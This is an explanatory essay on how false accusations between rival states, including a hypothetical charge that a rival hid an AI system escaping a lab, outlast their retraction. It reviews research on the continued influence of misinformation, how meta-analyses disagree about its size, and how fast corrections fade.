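# How long the damage from a false accusation lasts after it is withdrawn: disasters, attribution and AI incidents between rival states

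## What a false accusation of a hidden disaster claims, and what can outlast it

Governments sometimes accuse a rival of causing a disaster and covering it up, and later admit that they were wrong. The accusation has effects that outlast the admission. Some people go on believing the charge, and others drop it but still think less of the accused country. Copies of the charge stay in files and archives, and the accused government remembers it. All of this has happened with charges about weapons and nuclear tests. It could also happen with an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its operators' control.

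In an invented case, state A announces on March 2 that its rival, state B, has lost control of an AI system. A says the system broke out of a government laboratory and shut down card payments in two of B's provinces for nine hours, and that B's leaders have known this since the first evening and hidden it. Newspapers around the world carry the story, and B denies it. On March 23, A's government issues a short statement saying that, on further review, it no longer believes an AI system caused the failure.

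### Three claims in one charge

A made three separate claims in its announcement. The first was an event claim, that payments had stopped. The second was that B's runaway system had caused this, which is an attribution claim, meaning a claim about who or what caused an event. The third was a concealment claim, that B knew of a dangerous event and hid it.

Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others. Anyone who tried to buy groceries in the two provinces knows whether payments failed. Finding the cause requires server logs, which B controls. Whether B hid anything depends on what a handful of officials knew and when.

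The claims also depend on one another, though unevenly. If nothing happened, there was nothing to cause and nothing to hide, so disproving the event disposes of the whole charge. Disproving the cause does much less. The payments did fail, and B may well have kept quiet about it for a few days out of ordinary embarrassment. A careful reader can accept every word of A's statement of March 23 and still think that B covered something up, because A never said otherwise. (A charge can also invent the event. Had there been no outage, and had A relied only on a misread message about an escaped system, B would have faced the job of showing that nothing happened inside a laboratory that outsiders cannot enter.)

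Real withdrawals can be just as partial. The CIA (1997) dropped the idea that a tremor near a Russian test site was a nuclear explosion, but still held that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the site that same month.

Most laboratory studies of withdrawn claims test claims about what caused an event. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), people read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in a river, that a pharmaceutical company had dumped chemicals there, and then that no evidence incriminated the company. The correction withdraws the explanation, but the fish are still dead. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar story, in which a fire blamed on an arsonist turns out to have been caused by lightning. Readers in such studies often keep relying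 on the old explanation, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. These studies closely match A's attribution claim but are less like the concealment claim, so they may understate how well an accusation of concealment survives.

A's statement of March 23 is a retraction, meaning a statement that an earlier claim was wrong, with or without an explanation. If A had added that a faulty software update brought the payment network down, and that its analysts had misread a message between two engineers, the statement would have been a refutation, which is a retraction that also explains why the claim is false. "Correction" covers both, as well as fact-checks. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) cites several earlier studies in which refutations worked better than retractions that only labelled a claim false.

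But even a good refutation of the cause can leave the concealment claim unanswered. To answer it, A would also have to address B's conduct, for example by saying that B's engineers found the bad update the next morning and that B's officials had no AI incident to report. A government may be reluctant to do this, because explaining how it knows what B's officials knew could expose how it gathers intelligence, and because few governments are eager to clear a rival of dishonesty.

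### Why a charge of hiding is so hard to disprove

B's denial on March 2 helped it very little, even if B was innocent, because a guilty government would have denied the charge too.

Some made-up numbers show how little a denial is worth. Say an observer puts the chance that B is hiding an incident at 30 percent. An innocent B would certainly deny it, and a guilty B would deny it 95 times out of 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of guilt after the denial:

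(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The denial has moved the observer by one percentage point. An inspection should do more, but how much more depends on how well the observer thinks B can hide things. If inspectors would miss a real incident half the time, a clean report lowers the observer's estimate from 30 percent to about 18. If the observer thinks B could fool inspectors nine times out of ten, the estimate falls only to 28. A reputation for secrecy therefore weakens the evidence against an accusation, whether or not the accusation is true.

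In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) compared investigating an alleged cover-up with studying neutrinos, which are hard to detect but do not try to avoid detection. If the allegation is right, the people being investigated are working to defeat the investigation. Keeley concluded that on this assumption both missing evidence and contrary evidence can count in the theory's favor. The arithmetic above supports a weaker conclusion. A denial or a clean inspection should leave the observer about as suspicious as before, or slightly less. It should raise suspicion only if a guilty state would be more likely than an innocent one to produce it, which is rarely true of a plain denial.

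Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was hiding active weapons programs. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the presidential WMD Commission, begins its account of the error with a real deception. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had concealed a nuclear program far larger than any of them had estimated. From then on, they started from the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding weapons. The commission thought this was reasonable given Iraq's record, but criticized how the hypothesis turned into a presumption over the years, until analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

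The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows how this affected the way analysts treated evidence. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and most agencies believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes in conventional rockets it had declared to international inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a "cover story" and counted it as further evidence of deception. The commission said they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved." After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, as Iraq had said, and found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991.

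Better spying might not have helped much. Only a few of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to halt the work and destroy the stocks, and the commission thought doubts would have lingered even if an agent had reached one of them. A search under military occupation settled the matter, and no state accused of hiding an AI incident would volunteer for that.

### Withdrawn, disproved and disputed charges

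Nobody can measure the damage from a false accusation without first knowing that the accusation was false, and many accusations never reach that point.

Some false accusations end because the accuser withdraws them, as A did. The claim about Iraq's weapons also ended this way. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) recounts that both American parties eventually adopted the official position that the weapons were absent.

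In other cases the evidence turns against a charge and the accuser says nothing. The United States let its accusation over the 1997 tremor stand in this way for some weeks. The Jamestown Foundation's *CIA Erred in Nuclear Test Allegations* noted that Washington had not withdrawn the charge, although the evidence pointed to an earthquake, as Russia had said from the start. An accuser may never admit the mistake, and the audience then has to get the correction from somebody else, often the accused.

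Disputed accusations fall outside the subject, however much harm they may do, because nobody has shown them to be true or false. The origin of COVID-19 is an example. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. IANS's *Covid victims deserve truth* (2026) describes a later report, which says that China's refusal to cooperate makes it extraordinarily difficult for the United States to determine conclusively whether the virus was engineered in Wuhan. Millions of people hold firm views on the question, but a researcher cannot count those views as lasting effects of a false accusation while the accusation is unresolved.

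It helps to assess each claim in an accusation separately, because a state can withdraw one without withdrawing the others. By March 23, A has withdrawn its claim about the cause of the outage but not its claim that B hid something, for which it has produced no evidence. People in A who want to keep suspecting B can accept the correction and still rely on the second claim.

### Four kinds of damage

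Suppose A instead withdraws everything on March 23, including the concealment claim. Four kinds of damage could still remain.

The most obvious effect that can outlast a false accusation is false belief. Some people will still think that a runaway system in B shut down the payments, either because they missed the correction or because it did not change their minds. Surveys can detect this by asking people what they believe. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that years after the invasion of Iraq, about 20 to 30 percent of Americans believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found there, a stronger claim than the original accusation.

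A false accusation can also leave people with a worse opinion of the accused. A person may know that B's AI systems had nothing to do with the outage and still trust B a little less than before March. A bad opinion that outlasts the belief behind it is called a belief echo. Opinion should be counted separately from belief because misinformation moves attitudes considerably less than it moves beliefs, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). The evidence on withdrawn allegations against individual people is mixed, according to *Did he or didn't he*, a study of the question. One explanation it discusses is that a withdrawn allegation keeps affecting people's impression of someone only when it fits with what else they have heard about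 that person. If the same is true of countries, rivals are vulnerable to lasting damage, since a new charge against a rival usually fits with the old ones.

A false accusation can also survive in official assessments that nobody corrects. A's intelligence service will have written up the incident in the first week, and other agencies and allied governments will have used that report in their own. A press statement withdrawing the accusation does not recall those reports. The commission found a clear example from before the Iraq war. Information from a source whom officials already knew to be a fabricator went into the main intelligence estimate of October 2002, and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council, almost a year after the source had been officially discredited. The agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall or reissue such reports. This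 failure needs little psychological explanation, because a correction existed but was not passed on with the claim.

Finally, the accused state's grievance can outlast the accusation. B's government never believed the charge, so it learns nothing new about the outage from A's correction. In March, B learned that A was willing to accuse it in public on evidence that proved unsound within three weeks. B may also suspect that A knew how weak the evidence was. A correction can ease or worsen this grievance, depending on whether it comes with an apology. Russia demanded an apology from the United States in 1997, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

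The evidence on these four differs widely in kind. Laboratory studies measure false belief and opinion of the accused in individuals. Their strength is that researchers can give one group a correction, withhold it from another, and compare the two. Their weakness is that the conditions are far from those of real accusations. Hey and colleagues tested 435 people in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 32, none of whom had a rival to distrust or a career that depended on the answer. They read about an invented waterworks and answered the final questions after a 45-minute delay.

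The evidence on official assessments and on the grievance of an accused government comes from historical cases. These involve real governments and stretch over years, but we cannot observe what would have happened if the CIA had kept its suspicions to itself in 1997, so it is hard to say how much of the later mistrust the accusation caused and how much was already there. The cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about the fabricator in the Iraq estimate because a war followed and a president ordered an inquiry. When an agency quietly recalls a bad report and the recall works, an inquiry seldom follows to record it.

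## Why people keep using a claim they know was withdrawn

A newspaper reader in a third country might follow the payments story to its end, remember the correction, and still reason as if the charge were true. If a pollster asks her in April whether an escaped AI system shut down the payments, she says no and explains that A withdrew the charge. But if the pollster then asks why B has just dismissed the director of a government laboratory, she says it was probably over the AI accident.

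Psychologists have been producing this result in laboratories since 1988. They know fairly well what makes it stronger or weaker, but they agree much less about how large it is, partly because they measure it differently.

### The warehouse fire

Much of the research builds on a story about a warehouse fire, which the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used in the first of these experiments. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, adapted the story to find out why people keep using information after it has been discredited. Later researchers cite and copy their 1994 article, which reported five experiments, but the 1993 report sets out the reasoning with only two experiments.

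In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates at the University of Michigan read a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation of the fire. They read at their own pace and knew they would have to recall the material later. The messages described a short circuit near a closet. For one group, the fifth message added that the closet reportedly held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and the eleventh withdrew this claim, saying the closet had held neither.

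The students then wrote down what they remembered and what they thought had caused the fire. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" Two final questions checked whether they had noticed any correction. A coder who did not know each student's group counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas.

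Johnson and Seifert compared that count with those of two other groups. One read about the paint and gas in the closet and never saw a correction. The other read that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. This group had the same words in memory but no reason to connect them with the fire.

Students who never saw a correction made an average of 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas. Students who saw the correction made 3.40, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even though 80 percent of them recalled the correction when asked. The students who read about the store made only 1.13.

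When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13 percent of all the students named the paint and gas, but almost 65 percent referred to them somewhere in their answers without noting any doubt. A survey asking only "what caused it?" can therefore miss much of the influence that a claim still has. These percentages do not show that people consciously rejected the claim and used it anyway, because they cover all three groups, including students who received no correction.

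### How much of the claim survives

A count of 3.40 means little by itself, because people sometimes guess at paint or gas without any prompting. A more useful measure is the share of the claim's original effect that is left after the retraction, which can be called the persistence share:

persistence share = (retracted − never told) / (not retracted − never told)

Each term is the average score of one group. A share of 0 means that people who saw the retraction reason like people who never heard the claim, and a share of 1 means that the retraction did nothing. Treating the students who read about the store as the "never told" group, the first experiment gives:

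(3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13) = 2.27 / 2.75 ≈ 0.83

So about 83 percent of the claim's effect remained after the retraction. With only about 20 students in each group, the true figure could be much lower, or the retraction could have had no effect.

In their second experiment, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a different explanation would help. They gave 81 students a similar booklet. Some read only that the closet had been empty. Others also read, after this, that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table gives the average number of inferences of each kind that Johnson and Seifert reported, and the persistence shares calculated from those averages.

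| What the students read | Paint and gas inferences | Arson inferences | Persistence share, paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 100% by definition |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 92% |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 23% |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0% by definition |

The bare retraction again had almost no effect, even though 95 percent of the students who read it could recall it. Adding signs of arson cut the share who still used the withdrawn claim from 92 percent to 23 percent.

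Both shares are rough, because the group that never heard about the paint had read about the gasoline-soaked rags, which gave those students another cause to consider. Without that clue, a comparison group would probably have guessed at paint or gas more often, which would lower the 92 percent for the bare retraction somewhat. The 23 percent is more likely to be too low. The experiment had no group that read about both the paint and the rags but saw no retraction. Such a group would probably have scored below 4.32. If it had scored 3.5, an invented figure, the share would be 36 percent.

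The answer also depends on what one counts. Johnson and Seifert also counted mentions of the paint and gas, in either memory test, that students did not dispute. The arson explanation made little difference to this count, which was 3.25 with the explanation, 3.47 with no retraction, and 0.29 among students who had never read about the paint and gas. They concluded that an alternative explanation does not remove all influence of the discredited claim. That is fair, but some of these mentions come from the free recall test, where a student might bring up the paint only because the messages mentioned it. The inference questions are a better guide to what people would do with an accusation.

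### A smaller effect on repetition

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many older findings, so it matters whether this one holds up. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, translated the 1994 version of the story into French and ran it online. They excluded eight people who had not followed the instructions, which left 44 participants. Of these, 21 read in the sixth of 15 messages that the closet held paint and gas, then read a retraction in the thirteenth. The other 23 learned from the start that the closet was empty.

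Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions, instead of writing their own answers. Those who had read the false claim gave an average of 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on the paint and gas. The others gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The false claim therefore shifted about a tenth of the points, although both groups remembered the story equally well.

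Researchers usually express such differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Here *d* was 0.69, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. Because there were so few participants, the plausible range was wide, from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the closed questions, the online setting and the French-speaking participants may each have reduced the effect. They had no group that read the claim without a retraction, so a persistence share cannot be calculated from their results.

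An earlier study, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, had a different result. People who read the claim and its retraction referred to the paint and gas no more often than a comparison group did. But the comparison group had also read the false claim, in a correction saying that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that the claim had influenced both groups. Laurent and colleagues object that the result fits equally well with a correction that worked completely. They also point out that participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have made them take in the correction more thoroughly.

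People probably do keep relying on claims they know were withdrawn, but less than the classic experiments suggested. The effect may also vary between countries. Laurent and colleagues cite work by Xu and others that found it stronger among Chinese readers than Australian ones, which would matter for an accusation heard worldwide.

### Two explanations

Someone who follows a news story builds a mental account of what happened and why, which psychologists call a situation model. It contains the reported facts and the reader's own inferences, earlier knowledge and feelings. One explanation of the continued influence effect is that people do not fully update this model after a retraction. Readers of the fire story have already used the paint to explain the explosions and the fumes. Removing it would leave the fire without a cause, which is uncomfortable, so they keep some of it in their model.

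The other explanation is that people hold both the claim and the retraction in memory, and the failure happens later, when they answer a question. A question about toxic fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, but remembering that someone withdrew the claim takes effort. When that effort fails, they base their answer on the paint.

The Michigan experiments favor the idea of incomplete updating. If remembering the paint were enough to make students use it to explain the fire, those who read about the store should have done so too. Four in five of them could recall what the store sold, but they hardly ever used it in their explanations. The success of the arson explanation also supports this idea, since it gave students a replacement for the paint.

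The students' high recall of the correction also counts, but only weakly, against a failure of retrieval. They reported the correction when asked about corrections, but they may still have failed to think of it a few minutes earlier, when asked about fumes. Other experiments support the retrieval account more directly, because they show that the effect is stronger when the false claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well. Both processes could be at work in the same person.

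Hey and colleagues noted that nobody had measured situation models in these experiments, and set out to do so. They interrupted their waterworks story after the accusation against the company and again after the retraction. Each time they asked readers nine questions about matters such as the health risk of the water and the likely legal consequences. Readers could answer with or without assuming that the company was guilty, so the answers indicated how far the claim had become part of each reader's account of the event.

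The researchers also varied the speakers' credibility. The man who made the claim and the man who withdrew it were each described as either a professional journalist, with an example of his accurate reporting, or a blogger who had spread false or misleading information. Half of the participants got this description just before each statement. The other half saw only a name at first and got the description after answering questions about the statement. All participants had the descriptions well before the final test.

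This timing separates the two explanations. If people weigh the sources when they make a judgment, it should not matter much when they learned about them, as long as it was before the test. If people instead judge from a situation model they built while reading, information about the sources should matter only when it arrives in time to shape the model.

The results fit the second prediction. Among participants who knew the sources from the start, more of the claim remained after the retraction if the accuser was credible, and less remained if the corrector was credible. The two effects were about equally strong. Among participants who learned about the sources late, neither source's credibility made a detectable difference. In both groups, readers who kept more of the claim in their situation model after the retraction tended to agree with it more 45 minutes later (a correlation of .57 over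 the whole sample).

Some of the findings fit less neatly. Among participants who knew the sources early, the corrector's credibility affected final judgments partly independently of the situation model. The model that readers had built before the retraction also still predicted their judgments, separately from the updated one. Readers apparently kept the old account alongside the new one and drew on both.

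The experiment is strong evidence that reliance on a withdrawn claim depends on how people interpret an event while they are reading about it, but it does not rule out failures of retrieval. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the late condition may not have recalled who the sources were, although they think this unlikely. They also could randomly assign only the information that shapes people's situation models, not the models themselves. Because every participant saw a retraction, the experiment helps explain differences in how much of the claim survived but does not measure the total size of the effect.

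In the experiment, a speaker identified only by name also influenced readers' first account of the event about as much as the reputable journalist did. This matters for accusations between states because governments often attribute a charge to intelligence that they will not describe, and readers may give such a source the benefit of the doubt. If it came out on March 20 that A had relied on a single discredited informant, readers who had already included the informant's story in their understanding of events might not revise it. A newspaper would at least state the connection between the source and the claim, which the experiment did not do. Hey and colleagues suggest restating the claim when its source loses credibility, so that people reconsider the two together, but they did not test this.

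### Why the averages disagree

Estimates of the effect's size differ by a factor of seven or more between the two best-known meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments.

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was very small, with a correlation of −.05 (*d* of about 0.10), where 0 would mean that no effect remained. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

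*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis led by Man-pui Sally Chan, covered 52 samples with 6,878 participants. It found that misinformation persisted after correction, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.75 to 1.06, which is large by the usual conventions.

Part of the explanation is that the two teams averaged different experiments. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017) notes that Chan's 52 samples came from 20 experiments in only eight research reports. Several used stories like the warehouse fire, in which participants knew only what the experimenter told them about the event. False claims are very influential in that setting. *Debunking* gives their initial effect as a *d* of 2.41 to 3.08, so a large effect can remain even after a correction that mostly works.

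Dividing what persisted by the initial effect gives a rough persistence share of 24 to 44 percent, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. This is far below the 83 and 92 percent in the Michigan experiments, and it makes the 2017 figures look less bleak. Walter and Tukachinsky's remainder of 0.10 could likewise be a trivial or a substantial share of the initial effect. It would be a fifth if the claims in their studies had an initial effect of 0.5 (an invented figure), but only 4 percent if the initial effect was 2.5.

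Selective publication may widen the gap. Chan and Dolores Albarracín have found signs that researchers who study persistence tend not to publish experiments in which little persisted. That would inflate any average based on a few reports from specialists in the effect. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish experiments in which the correction failed.

Effects can also vary widely around an average near zero. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times before the correction, and when time had passed between the claim and the correction. The world's press repeated A's charge against B for three weeks, and many people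 in A would not welcome the withdrawal of a charge against a rival. In the correction's favour, A withdrew the charge itself. An average over 32 studies is a weak guide to a case with features of both kinds.

### The dispute over science claims

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published another meta-analysis, this one on false claims about science. They reported in its summary that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was a *d* of 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.26, so it could not be distinguished from zero. A quick reader could conclude from this that corrections do not work.

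The average does not show that corrections have no effect, because it combined two different quantities. One was how far a correction moved people away from the false claim, counted as positive. The other was how much of the claim's influence remained afterwards, counted as negative. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet had an effect.

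Simmons reanalyzed the data, treating the two quantities separately. The effect size (*d*) was 0.48 for the reduction in false beliefs after correction and 0.39 for their persistence. The combined figure was slightly above zero largely because the data contained more measurements of the reduction. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35 percent of the papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

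Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had combined the two quantities on purpose. They take "debunking" to mean showing that a claim is false, which is more than reducing belief in it. Zero on their scale means that the correction and the misinformation had equally strong effects. Combining the quantities also let the analysis use far more of the data, because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both. They also rejected the count of misreadings, finding that only six of the 52 papers Butler and colleagues had examined, not 18, claimed that corrections of science misinformation were ineffective.

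The critics have the stronger case on the question most readers care about, which is whether corrections help. A scale that gives a score of zero to a correction that removes half of a false belief will mislead people, however carefully it is defined. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its main results, but the dispute was never about the arithmetic. Chan and Albarracín themselves estimate the effect of corrections at a *d* of 0.39, a little below Simmons's figure because they used a different statistical model. They say they never suggested that corrections had no effect.

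Taken at face value, Simmons's two figures mean that corrections removed somewhat more than half of the influence and left somewhat less than half. Simmons advises against citing even these separate averages, because the experiments behind them differ so much. It is safer to say only that both are clearly above zero. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise conclude from the meta-analyses that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. They add that it also works outside the laboratory, citing effective fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

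### What makes a correction work better

The Michigan experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that an alternative explanation improves a correction. A bare retraction left nearly all of the claim's effect on inferences, while a retraction that offered arson as the explanation left about a quarter. Later experiments have confirmed that an alternative explanation helps but often doesn't remove the effect completely. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites a recommendation that the alternative explain as much as the false claim did and be about as complex. A faulty software update would not meet that standard in A's case, because it explains the outage but not B's silence.

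More detailed corrections also seem to work better, although the evidence is puzzling. *Debunking* found larger corrective effects in experiments with more detailed corrections, but also more persistence of the false claim. These comparisons are between experiments, not between people assigned to long or short corrections, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. For example, perhaps researchers write longer corrections for claims they expect to persist.

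Whether people come up with their own reasons to believe a claim may matter more than how long the correction is. The same meta-analysis found that claims persisted more when people had done so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes Albarracín as saying that the successful approach is to get people to think of reasons why the claim was wrong. Three weeks of television panels on how an AI system might have escaped from B's laboratory would instead encourage viewers to think of reasons why the accusation was right.

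Warnings can help if they are early and specific. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang reported in 2010 that telling people about the continued influence effect before they read a story reduced their reliance on the withdrawn claim but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts was less effective. Adding an alternative explanation to the specific warning reduced reliance further, but not to zero. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* concludes that refutations are more effective than advance warnings. It is also hard to warn people about an accusation that nobody expected. The nearest equivalent would be for journalists to say plainly in their first reports that A had shown no evidence and that governments have withdrawn such charges before.

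For years, many researchers advised against repeating a false claim when correcting it. People tend to believe what sounds familiar, so they worried that repeating the claim would make it more familiar and help it spread, an effect called a familiarity backfire. Experiments have mostly not found this effect. Three of them, with 1,718 participants in total, tested the most worrying case, in which people first encounter a false claim in its correction. A week later, these people held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. The results varied between the three experiments, but overall they were substantial evidence against a backfire.

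Repeating the claim once, next to the correction, can even help. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found in 2017 that retractions that repeated the false claim reduced reliance on it more than retractions that avoided it. Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske found in 2020 that reminders of false statements improved people's memory for the corrections and their belief in them, at least in the short term. This is likely because people who see both together notice the conflict and remember the two as a pair, so thinking of the claim later also brings back the correction. The gain is probably modest compared with the gain from a good alternative explanation, since Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that the format of a correction makes only a limited difference.

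In its March 23 statement, A could have repeated both parts of its charge, the runaway system and the cover-up, and followed each with what had really happened.

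## How quickly a correction wears off

Someone who followed the payments story in March will have forgotten much of it by the summer, including parts of the accusation and the correction. Whether she still suspects B will depend on which she forgot faster.

### Two clocks

An accusation raises belief in a false claim, and a correction lowers it again. Each effect weakens at its own rate, as if it ran on its own clock. The false belief left at any moment is roughly the difference between them:

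remaining false belief = what is left of the claim's effect − what is left of the correction's effect

Suppose A's accusation raised belief in the runaway system by 30 points on a 100-point scale, and the correction lowered it by 24 (all figures are invented). Belief would then be 6 points higher than if people had never heard the story. The table shows how this 6-point gap changes under different rates of fading.

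| How the two effects fade | Day of the correction | After 3 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halve every month | +6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| The claim halves every 3 months, the correction every month | +6 | +12 | +1.9 |
| The claim halves every month, the correction every 3 months | +6 | −8.3 | −1.5 |

In the second row, false belief doubles by late June even though nobody has repeated the accusation. In the third row, people come to believe the claim less than if they had never heard it. A fading correction therefore does no lasting harm as long as the claim fades at least as fast.

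### The 2020 election experiments

Some of the best evidence on fading comes from the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight online experiments with 17,681 participants in total. They tested 21 widely shared false claims and the articles about them by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization. On average, a claim had been online for only 13 days when the researchers used it.

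Each participant went through three trials, each about a different claim. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned them to see nothing about the claim, only the claim, or the claim followed by the fact-check. The claims appeared much as they had online, as Facebook posts, videos or fake news articles. Participants then said how accurate they thought each claim was and how sure they were. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 100 (certain it is true).

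Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points. Seeing the fact-check as well lowered belief by 10.5 points compared with seeing the claim alone, so people who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither. None of the fact-checks increased belief in the claim.

The researchers questioned participants again at least a week later, and in two of the eight experiments a third time, more than two weeks after the first session. About 66 percent of the correction's effect remained after one week and 50 percent after more than two, though the second figure is less certain because it comes from only six claims. The effect faded at a similar pace among Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the claim suited. That is mildly encouraging for A, where many people would find the correction unwelcome.

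These percentages refer to the gap of about 6 points between people who saw both the claim and the fact-check and people who saw neither, not to the 10.5 points. Coppock and colleagues could not follow people who had seen only the false claim, because they thought it unethical to leave anyone misinformed and showed those people the fact-check at the end of the first session.

As a result, the experiments cannot separate how fast the claim's effect fades from how fast the correction's does. After a week, the gap between the two effects had shrunk from about 6.2 points to 4.1. If the claim's effect had not faded at all, the fact-check was still worth 8.4 points, or 80 percent of its original effect. If the claim's effect had disappeared, the fact-check was worth only 4.1 points, or 39 percent. The results fit both possibilities and everything in between. But they show that the correction still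 outweighed the claim at both follow-ups, so false belief did not rebound within those weeks as it does in the second row of the table.

### From weeks to years

We can learn little by extending these figures to accusations between states, whose damage could last for years. Two simple curves, neither of them from the election study, illustrate this.

The first assumes that the effect loses the same proportion every week. If 66 percent is left after one week, then after *t* days:

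share left = 0.66^(*t*/7)

This gives a half-life of about 12 days. The second curve assumes that the loss slows down as time passes. If the later follow-up took place on day 14, a power curve that passes through both measurements is:

share left = 0.50 × (14/*t*)^0.40

| Time since the correction | Same proportion lost every week | Loss slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 66% | 66% |
| 2 weeks | 44% | 50% |
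| 1 month | 17% | 37% |
| 3 months | under 1% | 24% |
| 1 year | 0% | 14% |
| 10 years | 0% | 5% |

The curves are six points apart at two weeks, and the measurements are too imprecise to choose between them with confidence. After a year, one curve falls to zero and the other to about a seventh of the effect.

Even the 14 percent estimate depends heavily on the assumed follow-up time and the shape of the curve. If the later follow-up came after 21 days on average, which "more than two weeks" allows, the same kind of curve would leave 24 percent after a year. The power curve also goes above 100 percent during the first two days, which makes no sense. A version that starts at 100 percent and still passes through both measurements leaves only 5 percent after a year. Studies that last a few weeks cannot show how much remains after years.

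### Other follow-ups disagree

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who worked on the election experiments, had earlier tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They reported in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) that fact-checks lowered false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. According to Coppock and colleagues, the follow-up covered three of the countries and found lasting gains in accuracy on 11 of 17 issues, with 40 percent of the original effect left. A later study by Porter, Wood and Yamil Velez, *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, found 39 percent of the effect left after two weeks.

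Coppock and colleagues also cite an exception. During the pandemic, another team showed people in the United States and Great Britain fact-checks of four claims about COVID-19, including the accusation that China had created the virus as a bioweapon. Right after reading them, people rated the claims about 30 percent less accurate in the United States and 45 percent less accurate in Britain. When the researchers asked again, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, they could no longer detect a benefit. Given the margins of error, at most a quarter of the original effect could have remained in the United States, and at most about a third in Britain.

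This experiment measures how quickly a correction wears off more directly than the election study does. Nobody saw the false claims presented as true during the experiment, so the two groups differed only in whether they had read the fact-checks. Some participants read the same fact-checks again in the next round of the survey. Their belief in the false claims fell again, but the second reading had no more effect than a first one. Seven months later, the American participants showed no consistent effect from either reading.

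The fact-checks also briefly lowered belief that China was covering up a leak from one of its laboratories, a claim they had not mentioned. Because the origin of the virus is unresolved, nobody knows whether this made people's beliefs more accurate. But it suggests that correcting a claim about who caused an incident can temporarily weaken belief in a related claim about a cover-up, even if the correction does not address it.

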